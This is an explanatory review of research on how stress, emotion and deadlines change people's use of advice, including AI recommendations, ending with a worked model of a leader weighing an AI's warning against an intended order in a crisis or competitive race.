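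Cingl recruited 140 people, most of them students. Half gave a two-minute speech as if applying for a job, in front of a camera and two people in white coats who showed no reaction. They then repeatedly subtracted 17, starting from 4,578. The other half read a text aloud in a low voice and counted in easy steps. Compared with the easy version, the stressful one raised the hormone cortisol by about 1.1 standard deviations and made people more nervous. It also raised their heart rates while they were doing it, although the evidence for this was weaker.

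Before and after this, participants guessed whether the computer had chosen a bag of mostly blue marbles or a bag of mostly yellow ones. They saw a few marbles from the chosen bag and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each bag was. They then learned which bag one or more other participants thought more likely, and could move the slider again. Because the proportions of marbles were known, Cingl could calculate how far a perfectly rational person would have moved the slider.

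He expected stress to make people follow others more. The estimated extra effect of stress on how they used other people's choices was −0.015 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.945, so an effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. Stress also did not clearly make people's judgments less accurate.

The experiment is careful, but it does not quite test the use of advice. Participants saw what strangers had concluded from a few marbles, and nobody was trying to help or persuade them. A leader usually consults an expert to learn something the leader could not work out alone, but participants had no reason to suspect that a stranger had such knowledge.

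Stress can also make warnings less effective. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, researchers put some participants through a stressful task and then asked everyone to read real articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. Most participants were not very worried at first, and the articles were generally alarming. Concern tended to rise, but less among the stressed participants, and least among those whose cortisol had increased most. Stressed participants also described the chemical less negatively when they passed the information on to someone else.

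Of these studies, this one is the closest to cautionary advice, because the articles warned people about something they had considered fairly safe. However, the stress was unrelated to the chemical. A warning about a missile attack would itself be stressful, and we cannot tell from this experiment whether stress caused by a warning makes people dismiss it. The participants also did not have to give anything up, whereas a leader who abandons a plan does.

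The kind of stress may matter as well as the amount. In *Decisions Under Distress*, Kassam, Koslov and Mendes (2009) distinguished challenge, in which people find a situation demanding but think they can cope, from threat, in which they think they cannot. They gave encouraging feedback to produce challenge and discouraging feedback to produce threat, and recorded how participants' hearts and blood vessels responded. Participants then answered questions that people tend to approach by starting from a number they know. Someone unsure when George Washington became president might start from 1776 and move to a later date. Participants in the challenge group moved further from their starting points than those in the threat group.

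If people discount advice because they stay too close to their first estimate, threat should make them discount it more. Kassam, Koslov and Mendes did not give participants advice, so this remains a prediction. The prediction conflicts with the idea that losing confidence makes people more receptive to advice, since people who feel unable to cope are presumably not very confident.

No experiment seems to have caused acute stress, confirmed it with physical measurements and then measured the weight of advice. The closest studies found that stressed people followed a partner more than unstressed people did, followed strangers just as much, and responded less to alarming articles. These studies used different stressors and different kinds of information, so we can't tell which difference explains the results.

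### What the co-authors know about the data

In June 2023, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had tampered with the data in four papers that Gino co-wrote. Harvard Business School, where she was a professor, had already investigated the same papers. Its committee concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the school put her on unpaid leave. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. She sued Harvard and the three bloggers in 2023, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims but allowed part of her case against Harvard to continue.

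The 2008 and 2012 papers on advice were not among the four, but they belong to a much larger group that Gino's co-authors have had to reconsider. The Many Co-Authors project asked those co-authors what they knew about each study, starting with whether Gino was involved in collecting the data. A "yes" could mean, for example, that she ran the study on her survey account, supervised the assistants who ran it, or received the data from someone else.

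Many Co-Authors records Schweitzer's answers for the 2008 paper, and Many Co-Authors also has answers from Brooks for the 2012 paper.

| Experiments | Was Gino involved in collecting the data? | Did a co-author ever have the raw data? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008: both | Yes | Schweitzer never did |
| 2012: 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6 | Yes, according to both co-authors | Neither ever did |
| 2012: 4 and 5a | Neither co-author knows | Schweitzer never did; Brooks does not know |
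| 2012: 5c | Neither co-author knows | Schweitzer never did; Brooks did, but no longer does |

Neither Brooks nor Schweitzer now has the data needed to reproduce any result in either paper. The site invites authors to say whether they plan to retract or replicate a paper, but neither co-author has posted a statement about these two.

Missing data do not prove that anyone made them up. Researchers in 2008 seldom had to publish their data, and often one author ran the experiments and sent the others only the results. Old files also get lost when people change universities and computers. Co-authors of genuine experiments from that period could give the same answers as Brooks and Schweitzer.

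The missing data matter because the printed statistics have unresolved problems, such as the mismatched numbers of participants in 2008 and the apparently swapped confidence ratings in 2012. Honest mistakes could explain all of them, and an independent researcher with the original files could probably find out what happened in most cases.

The doubts are stronger for some results than for others. Experiment 5c is the main evidence that anxious people cannot tell a good adviser from a mediocre one, and it is the only experiment in either paper for which a co-author remembers having the raw data. The only experiment in either paper that directly compared anger and anxiety is one of those in which both co-authors say Gino was involved.

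New experiments would be more useful than the old data files because they could show whether the effects are real. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2008 or 2012 experiments. There has been one of a 2007 paper in which Gino and Don Moore reported that people use advice differently in easy and difficult tasks. In a statement on Many Co-Authors dated November 2024, Moore says that the replication failed to confirm their results and that he is unsure what to believe about the paper's claims. He thinks Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and he never had the raw files.

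The failed replication is only weak evidence about the other two papers, because a real effect can fail to appear in a new sample and the 2007 paper did not concern emotions. Still, it is some reason to want independent evidence before relying on precise figures from this group of studies. Tzioti's result for unrelated anger and gratitude is a more direct reason.

### The independent evidence

Even without the 2008 and 2012 papers, there is some evidence that emotions affect the use of advice. It is strongest for emotions about the adviser or oneself, and weakest for anger and anxiety with unrelated causes, the emotions those two papers mainly studied. Much of the remaining evidence compares one emotion with another. If grateful people take more advice than angry people, gratitude may have increased the use of advice, anger may have reduced it, or both. Researchers need a neutral group to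 tell which.

| State | Evidence that remains | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | De Hooge and colleagues: less use of advice than with gratitude, and less when the anger is at others than at oneself. Tzioti: low weight for an adviser who caused the anger, but no sign of a reduction for a stranger. Dunn and Schweitzer: less trust in people one does not know well. | Tzioti had no neutral group, and the advisers who caused anger had sometimes given poor help. Myers and Tingley found no effect of anger on trust. |
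| Gratitude | De Hooge and colleagues: more use of advice than with anger. Tzioti: high weight for an adviser who had helped before. Dunn and Schweitzer: more trust. | In Tzioti's experiment, unrelated gratitude did not raise the use of advice above the level for unrelated anger. |
| Anxiety | Mostly indirect. Less confident people take more advice, which suggests that anxious people would too. | Myers and Tingley found that anxiety lowers trust, which suggests the opposite. The evidence that anxiety reduces discernment comes from the 2012 paper. |
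| Shame and pride | De Hooge and colleagues: more use of advice with shame than with pride. Tzioti: the same directions when the adviser was part of the event. | Some methods also gave people real information about their own ability. |
| Envy | Ronayne and Sgroi: more envious people followed good advice more often in a task of skill. | Envy was a lasting trait here, and the effect disappeared when the adviser was highly paid. |
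| Acute stress | Driskell and Salas: more use of a partner's answers. Cingl: no change in the use of others' choices. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*: a weaker response to alarming articles. | The results conflict, and none of these studies measured the weight of advice. |
| Sleep loss | Häusser and colleagues: more use of advice, especially from a mediocre adviser, with most discernment intact. | One experiment, with no measure of confidence. |

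## Time pressure: from alarms to AI recommendations, 2001 to 2026

Most of the experiments on emotion and stress gave participants unlimited time to consider the advice, which people in a crisis rarely have. Researchers in aviation, medicine and computing have studied how people use advice under deadlines, mostly advice from machines. Some found that people follow advice more when hurried, and others found that they follow it less. Both results are possible because a deadline can reduce the time people have before the advice arrives or after it.

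### Before the advice and after it

An officer judging whether a radar track is a missile might study the screen and form an opinion before seeing the computer's assessment. If she had only a few seconds with the screen, she has little evidence to weigh against the computer's answer and may doubt her own. People with less confidence take more advice, so cutting the time before the advice should make her more likely to follow it.

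She may also be right to follow it. If her errors and the computer's are unrelated and neither leans high or low, the weight that makes her final estimate most accurate is

best weight on advice = her error variance / (her error variance + the computer's error variance)

If the two are equally accurate at first and haste then doubles her error variance, the best weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

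Now suppose she had a long look at the screen but has only a few seconds left when the computer gives a different answer. To change her mind, she would have to read its reasons, compare them with what she saw, and decide which answer is wrong. Keeping her first answer takes no time, so having less time after the advice should make her more likely to keep it, whether the advice is good or bad.

If the computer's assessment appears together with the radar picture, the operator has no earlier answer of her own to keep, and agreeing is the quickest thing to do. A deadline probably makes people more likely to keep whichever answer they already have, much as a need for closure makes them stick with the first answer they reach.

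The explanation has two weak points. First, Kruglanski found that people short of time are often more confident, so a brief look might not leave the officer in doubt. Second, many deadlines cover the whole decision, so she can choose how to divide the time, and the explanation then makes no firm prediction.

### Pilots, aerial photographs and luggage

Early research on machine advice under time pressure came largely from aviation and the military. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had a display that told them what to do about it, and the rest had no aid. Accurate aids helped, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than those without one, especially if the display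 gave instructions.

That experiment shows that wrong advice can do harm in an emergency, but every pilot had to act quickly, so it doesn't show whether time pressure made the harm worse. Rice and Keller (2009) compared shorter and longer time limits and reported that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) also varied when the advice came. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, and saw an automated aid's advice before searching in one experiment and after searching in the other. In the first experiment, the shorter limit made people less accurate with or without the aid. In the second, it reduced accuracy only for those without the aid. Advice may have made up for a poor look at the image, as the explanation predicts if the time before the advice is short. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues,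 2026) cites the study as one in which people relied on automation less when time was critical, so stable accuracy does not prove that they relied on it more.

None of the judge-advisor experiments described earlier compared a short deadline with a longer one, so almost all the evidence on deadlines and advice comes from studies of machine advisers. People may treat advice from a colleague differently.

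### Shortening each period separately

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long participants had before giving an initial answer and how long they then had to consider an AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated how many objects they saw.

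Participants followed the AI more often when they had longer to consider its suggestion. This supports the idea that people are more likely to keep their first answer when they have little time after the advice. The evidence that a hurried first look makes people follow advice is much weaker, because the time before the first answer had different effects in different tasks. Overall, participants tended to keep their first answers, as people do with human advisers.

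*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared advice that came with the question and advice that came after a first answer, but did not separate the two periods. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each patient, they read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one of several medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one about 20%, and a wrong one about 20%. A participant who always copied the AI would have earned an accuracy score of 0.70.

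In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw one clock timing the whole session and another showing a recommended 60 seconds per patient. Those who answered before seeing the advice then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. Participants could exceed these limits, but the clock changed colour as time ran out. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants matched.

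| Advice | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| With the question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| A random mix of all three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The clocks increased overreliance when the advice came with the question (p = .008). When people had answered first, the increase was smaller and, judging by the printed standard errors, could easily be due to chance. In the group that received a random mix, overreliance fell slightly. The two increases differ by only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the experiment does not establish that answering first protects people from the effect of a deadline, although the pattern is what one would expect if hurried people stick to an answer they have already given.

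Some of the measured overreliance may also be coincidence. A hurried participant who stopped at the first medicine that worked could match the AI's second-best recommendation without relying on it. People without advice chose worse medicines under time pressure, so time pressure probably made these chance matches more common.

Even so, following the AI more may have been reasonable. Participants who saw the question and the advice together scored 0.11 higher than people without advice when there were no clocks, and 0.23 higher when there were. With clocks, they took 41 seconds per patient, compared with 55 for those who answered before seeing the advice. Time pressure made people much worse at finding the right medicine on their own, and the AI's advice made up for most of that loss.

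A smaller experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each participant worked through four five-minute shifts, with the clocks present in every other one. Overreliance on advice that came with the question was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference (p = .13). People who had worked under the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, which may explain the weaker result. If people do the same outside the laboratory, removing a deadline may not restore careful thinking straight away.

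Participants who overrelied on advice in the first half of the main experiment tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard problems under time pressure, people who tended to overrely scored 55% when the advice came with the question and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way but were slower when they had to answer first. The average effect of a deadline may therefore describe few individual people.

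### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Few experiments on deadlines have used professionals doing their own work. For *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people who routinely work with tissue samples, including 25 pathologists. Most participants had at least 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

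The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still submit an answer when the countdown ended.

Average reliance on the AI was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this difference with a one-sided paired t-test on the 28 participants' averages, t(27) = −2.80, p = .005. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about .01, which is still significant. The difference is small in practical terms. If the AI's estimate was 20 percentage points from the participant's own, a rise of 0.06 would move the final estimate about one more point toward the AI's.

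The measure used here is close to the weight of advice but has a flaw:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

If the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, this measure equals the weight of advice. But it can be above zero even when a pathologist ignores the AI. Suppose she estimates 40% in the first round and 45% two weeks later, only because her judgments vary a little. If the AI said 60%, her measured reliance is 5/(15 + 5), or 0.25. If her second estimate were 35% instead, it would still be 0.17.

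Unsteady judgments therefore count as reliance, and people who get ten seconds with an image probably make more of them. Part of the increase from 0.49 to 0.55 may reflect these unsteady judgments rather than greater use of the AI.

In their 2026 paper, Rosbach and colleagues analysed the same kind of data with a regression that predicts a person's final estimate from their own earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had more influence with the countdown than without it, but still slightly less than the person's own. Unsteady judgments can still distort this kind of analysis. If the earlier estimate is noisy, it predicts the final one less well, and some of its influence can appear to come from the AI's estimate, because both depend on what is in the image.

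The pathologists had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier. When the AI's estimate appeared, they had ten seconds to both look at the image and weigh the advice. In timing, they were closer to Swaroop's participants who saw the advice with the question than to those who had just given an answer. The increase in reliance fits that comparison.

Low confidence does not seem to be the reason. On a five-point scale, participants' average confidence in their AI-assisted estimates was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a decrease, but it is too small to explain much. However, they asked about confidence after the advice, and seeing the AI's estimate may have reassured people who would otherwise have felt unsure. Participants who had been more confident when working alone did rely on the AI less, as did the more experienced ones.

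The 2024 paper also reports that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that agrees with one's own view. Among inaccurate final estimates, each extra point between the AI's advice and the person's earlier estimate was associated with an extra 0.65 points between the advice and the final estimate. Under the countdown, this fell to 0.56. But the same figures would result if people gave all advice a weight of 0.35 without the countdown and 0.44 with it, whether or not it agreed with their own view. The decrease may just reflect greater reliance on advice, not weaker confirmation bias.

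### Ten minutes or thirty with a chatbot

Cabinet meetings allow much more time for a decision than a countdown of a few seconds. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a longer task and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They asked 393 people to imagine being city councillors. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the city's water and offered to help pay for the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some relevant and trustworthy and some not, and wrote an essay on whether the city should accept the offer.

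Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write their essays. In pilot tests without a limit, people took about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for mistakes and repetition.

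| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

On average, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes, but those who began on their own did better when they had 30. There is strong evidence that time changed the effect of access (p < .001). With 10 minutes, however, early or continuous access was significantly better than late access but not significantly better than no access. With 30 minutes, no individual difference between essay scores was significant.

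Early access to the chatbot seems to have kept people from using extra time well. Given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started without the chatbot added about two arguments that it had not given them, while those who had it throughout added almost none (0.07 on average). Those who had it throughout also remembered less of the documents than people without it, and were worse at judging which documents to trust.

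The groups with late access to the chatbot come closest to a leader who has formed a view before consulting an AI. The late-access group that had 30 minutes in total, 10 of them with the chatbot, wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. It averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without the chatbot, although the two groups gave about the same number of arguments in total. Of the 48 people in the late-access group, 15 gave more balanced arguments after the chatbot became available. Eight of these had previously argued only against the offer, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's responses.

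When the total time was 10 minutes, people with late access could use the chatbot for a little over three minutes. They added only 0.68 arguments on average in that time, and 38% said they could not use the chatbot effectively. The result fits the idea that people need time after advice to revise what they think. However, the shorter limit also gave them less time to form a view beforehand, so the result can't isolate the effect of having less time after advice.

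The essay scores also do not measure how many people changed their decisions, since a person can add opposing arguments without changing their mind. In the 30-minute group, 31% of those with late access used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance. One participant had already decided and written the essay, then asked for the pros and cons to strengthen the argument. A leader could likewise use an AI's advice to strengthen the case for an order they had already decided to give.

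### Using more advice and telling good from bad

Total reliance and discernment are easy to separate when people choose between following an AI and overriding it. Let p be the share of occasions on which the AI is right, h the share of right advice that people follow, and f the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

total reliance = ph + (1 − p)f

discernment = h − f

If overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision, as in a choice between two options,

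accuracy = ph + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Suppose a deadline makes people follow 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice. Their discernment stays the same, but their accuracy changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points, where p is the share of advice that is right. Accuracy rises by 5 points if the AI is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls if it is usually wrong.

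*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study without deadlines, reports that more detailed advice and explanations together raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. The improvement came from people following the AI more often, not from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with it. Overall, they overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, which shows only a modest ability to distinguish them.

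In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) measured separately how people under a deadline used right and wrong advice. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people can do only slightly better than chance. Each participant judged a review, saw an AI's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half.

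Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the ordinary condition, a correct answer earned $0.50. In another, participants also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. In the deadline condition, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and some read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

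The deadline hurt decisions most in the group with written explanations. These participants switched to the AI's answer less often when they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and gave up their own answer more often when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both changes were significant (p < .01, before any correction for the number of tests). The group that saw highlighted words changed in the same directions, but by less.

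Haduong and Smith conclude that the deadline made people rely on the AI more. Greater reliance explains why people gave up correct answers, but not why they followed correct advice less often, since someone who always copied the AI would adopt all of its correct advice. The results look more like people became worse at judging when to switch to the AI's answer. One participant reported going along with the AI in the timed cases, so responses may have varied between people.

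These results call for caution. With eight reviews per condition, each participant had only a few chances to correct a mistake or defend a right answer. ChatGPT could write an equally plausible explanation for either verdict, so the explanations did little to help people tell good advice from bad, even when they had time to read them. In a statistical model of the combined results, time pressure was associated with less willingness to defend a correct answer but had no clear effect on adopting correct advice.

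Unlike the deadline, the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. A leader facing high stakes and little time may feel pressure both to slow down and to hurry. The experiment cannot show which pressure would be stronger, because no participant faced the deadline and the threat of loss together.

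The pathologists' results are harder to interpret. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, a participant switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing an inaccurate AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. The countdown did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. However, there were only about 40 such errors in 560 estimates, and splitting them by time limit leaves too few for a firm conclusion about their frequency or size.

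Hurried participants in Swaroop's experiment clearly followed bad advice more often, but they may have followed good advice more often too, so the experiment does not show that they became worse at telling the two apart. Their accuracy barely fell, although people without the AI did much worse, which suggests that good advice continued to help them. Across these studies, the evidence that a deadline can make people follow an AI more often is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at judging when to follow it.

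*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that a 15-minute limit may have encouraged its participants to accept plausible answers with little checking. This could be a sensible way to manage time rather than a sign of poor judgment, particularly if checking one answer would leave no time for the next.

### Where the results conflict

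| Study | When the advice came | What the limit shortened | Use of advice under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | Time before the advice | More or less, depending on the task |
| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | Time after the advice | Usually less |
| Swaroop and colleagues | With the question | The whole decision | More bad advice followed |
| Swaroop and colleagues | After a first answer | Both periods | No clear change |
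| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, two weeks after a first estimate | The whole decision | Slightly more |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | Both periods, under one limit | With written explanations, less right advice and more wrong advice followed |

The timing of the advice explains much of the pattern. In both studies that showed the advice with the question, people relied on it more under a deadline. When people had just given their own answer, they relied on the advice less under a deadline or showed no clear change, except in the hotel-review study, where they used wrong advice more. Swaroop and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others, in which people with more time were better able to move away from an AI's recommendation and use their own knowledge.

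The task probably matters because extra time helps more in some tasks than in others. In the alien-treatment task, people without an AI scored much higher without time pressure because they could work through the rules. In the hotel-review task, the threat of losing money made people take longer but hardly improved their accuracy. Limiting the time before advice appears should increase reliance mainly when people know that more time would have helped. This may explain why Cao and her colleagues found different effects for spatial problems and counting, but they would need to vary how much extra time helps to confirm it.

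Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some count how often people switch to the AI's answer, some calculate how far people move towards it, and others assess whether people relied on it when they should have. These measures can give different results for the same behaviour. If hurried people follow correct advice less often and wrong advice more often, the number of switches may stay the same while their decisions get worse. Swaroop's experiment counted only agreement with wrong advice, so it would have recorded this change as an increase in reliance.

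A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could separately vary how much time people have before and after the advice, make some of the advice wrong, and ask people how confident they felt just before the advice appeared. Cao's experiment comes closest on timing, and Haduong and Smith's on the quality of the advice. None of the experiments with language models described here combined the two.

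Real deadlines differ from the ones in these experiments. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a pile of specimens to finish rather than a time limit for each, so they can spend longer on a difficult case and make up the time on others. Haduong and Smith's participants had 30 seconds per review under the deadline but used only about 20 on average, so they may have responded more to a feeling of hurry than to a lack of time. Zhi hopes to study real, high-stakes decisions next, such as how recruiters use AI to choose whom to hire, according to Fu's article on the chatbot experiment for the University of Chicago.

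## AI advice against an intended order in a crisis or a race

In most experiments on AI advice, the AI helps people answer a question. A harder case is when someone has already decided what to do and the AI advises against it. Suppose a prime minister intends to respond to an attack by disabling the attacker's power grid, and the AI system that would prepare the operation recommends waiting a day. The prime minister is the AI's principal (the person or body whose instructions it carries out) and can overrule it.

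| | Most experiments on advice | The prime minister | Likely effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A guess made minutes earlier | A plan already defended in front of colleagues | Less weight |
| Decision | An estimate, which can move part of the way | An order to give or hold back | Unclear |
| Stakes | A small bonus | Lives, and perhaps the prime minister's career | Unclear, since high stakes bring both care and pressure |
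| Emotion | None, or an emotion unrelated to the task | Anger at the attacker, or fear of what comes next | Depends on the emotion |
| Power | A student or paid volunteer | A head of government | Less weight |
| Adviser | A person, in nearly all the work on emotion | A machine | Unclear |

The effect of commitment is the easiest to predict. People discount advice more when they already have an answer of their own, even a trivial one, and a prime minister is far more committed to an intended order. The difference between an estimate and an order may matter less than it seems, because a leader can sometimes move partway toward the advice, as people do with estimates, by attacking fewer targets or waiting six hours instead of a day.

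### When refusing a warning is reasonable

A leader who ignores a fairly reliable warning is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that 5% of plans like the prime minister's end in disaster, and that the AI warns against 80% of the dangerous plans and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such plans, 50 are dangerous and the AI warns against 40 of them. It also warns against 190 of the 950 safe plans. Only 40 of its 230 warnings are therefore correct, and a warning raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 17.4%:

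(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.174

If a disaster would cause 100 units of loss and waiting would prevent it, waiting prevents an average of 17.4 units of loss per warning. A delay is therefore worthwhile if it causes 10 units of loss, but not if it causes 25. A government that heeded all 230 warnings would prevent 4,000 units of loss, while the delays would cause 2,300 units at 10 per delay or 5,750 at 25.

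The AI would have to be considerably better at telling dangerous plans from safe ones to justify the more harmful delay. If it still caught 80% of dangerous plans, it could warn against at most about 12.6% of safe ones.

The calculation also assumes that waiting removes the danger. More generally, a delay is worthwhile if

chance of disaster × loss × share of the danger that waiting removes > cost of waiting

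If another day would remove only half of the danger, waiting would save 8.7 units, and the prime minister could reasonably refuse to wait even if the delay caused a loss of only 10. The AI's warning is also worth less if it rests on intelligence the prime minister's staff have already considered, because the original 5% already reflects some of it.

### How a race changes the calculation

A rival can increase the expected loss from waiting. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 10 units and raises the chance that a rival acts first by 30 percentage points, and losing the race would mean a further loss of 50. The expected loss from waiting is then 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 25 units, and the same warning no longer justifies the delay. The leader can therefore believe everything the AI says about the danger and still go ahead.

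A race can also make waiting less useful. If the rival is likely to carry out the same dangerous plan and the disaster would hurt both sides, one side's delay removes only part of the danger.

Both sides may then reject warnings even though they would be better off if both heeded them. If each knew that the other would also wait, neither would lose its place, and each would again give up 10 units by waiting and save at least 17.4. But each must trust the other to wait. An agreement that both sides could verify might solve this problem, but a more persuasive AI adviser would not.

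AI companies face a similar incentive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the example's terms, a company with a long lead would lose something like 10 units by pausing, while one with a rival close behind might lose 25. The policy illustrates the incentive, but it doesn't show how people respond to warnings.

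Leaders can also overestimate the harm a delay would do. If waiting would raise the rival's chance of acting first by only 10 percentage points, the expected loss from the delay is 15 units, and waiting is worthwhile. The leader usually cannot check this figure, and in 1914 several governments believed that they had run out of choices while their opponents still had some. An AI that estimated the rival's progress as well as the danger of the plan would help the leader judge the risk of waiting, on which the decision depends.

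### How emotion changes the same calculation

Suppose the prime minister is so angry that he distrusts everything he is told, and believes that the AI catches only 40% of dangerous plans instead of 80%. He will then think the warning raises the chance of disaster to just 9.5%. He will refuse to wait even if the delay does 10 units of harm, although he should wait given the AI's actual record. Emotion could also affect his view of the plan itself. The figures below are illustrations, since no experiment has measured such changes.

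| State of mind | Believed chance of disaster before the warning | Believed share of dangerous plans the AI catches | Believed chance after the warning | Waits at a cost of 10? | Waits at a cost of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5% | 80% | 17.4% | Yes | No |
| Angry, and distrusts the AI | 5% | 40% | 9.5% | No | No |
| Very sure of the plan | 2.5% | 80% | 9.3% | No | No |
| Anxious about the plan | 10% | 80% | 30.8% | Yes | Yes |

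A leader's distrust of the AI and his confidence in his own plan affect the decision in nearly the same way, but they call for different remedies. Evidence of the AI's past accuracy might persuade a leader who distrusts the AI, but it would do little to persuade one who already accepts that accuracy and thinks his own plan is exceptionally good.

Anxiety can lead to the opposite mistake. The anxious leader in the table waits even at a cost of 25 units, when a calm one would rightly go ahead. If anxiety also reduces discernment, he may give too much weight to a poor AI's advice. A warning from a system that flags 60% of dangerous plans and 40% of safe ones would raise the estimated chance of disaster from 5% to only 7.3%. A leader who treated that warning like one from the better system would wait, even though the added risk is too small to justify a delay costing 10 units.

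The refusal alone does not show whether emotion caused it. At a cost of 25 units, the angry leader and the calm one both refuse, and both are right. An observer could learn more by asking the leader how often the AI's warnings are correct and comparing his answer with its record. A leader who gives the right figure and cites the rival as his reason has given others something they can examine. One who says the AI is useless, when its record is good, is probably not weighing the warning on its merits.

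Anger can also change what a leader wants. If he values retaliation for its own sake, he might accept that the chance of disaster is 17.4% and still think a day's delay is not worthwhile. Better information about risk would not change his mind. Whether he is making a mistake depends on whether he would still endorse that goal when calm.

### What anxiety, anger and deadlines predict

Each of the states and deadlines tested in earlier experiments suggests how a leader would treat the AI's warning. An early deadline leaves him little time to form a plan before the warning arrives, and a late one leaves him little time between the warning and the order.

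| Condition | Predicted response to the warning | Nearest test | Status for an AI's warning against a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Heeds it more, but takes less account of how reliable the AI is | The 2012 experiments with human advisers, whose data nobody can now check | Inferred |
| Anger at an opponent | Heeds it less, if distrust spreads to the AI | The 2008 and 2012 experiments found this for strangers' advice, but Tzioti did not | Inferred, on weak evidence |
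| Anger at the AI for objecting | Heeds it less | Tzioti's students gave little weight to advisers who had made them angry | Inferred |
| Early deadline | Heeds it more, because the plan is less developed | Tested with AI advice on puzzles, where the result depended on the task | Inferred |
| Late deadline | Keeps to the plan | Tested with AI advice on puzzles, with mostly this result | Inferred |

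The predictions for deadlines have better support than those for emotions because some of the deadline tests used AI advisers. But participants in those tests were trying to find a right answer and had no reason to want a particular one.

The prediction for a late deadline also depends on what happens if the leader does nothing. Participants who ran out of time could keep their first answer. If the operation will go ahead unless the prime minister stops it, a shortage of time likewise favours the plan. But if the operation needs his signature by midnight, hesitating is enough to cause the delay that the AI recommended.

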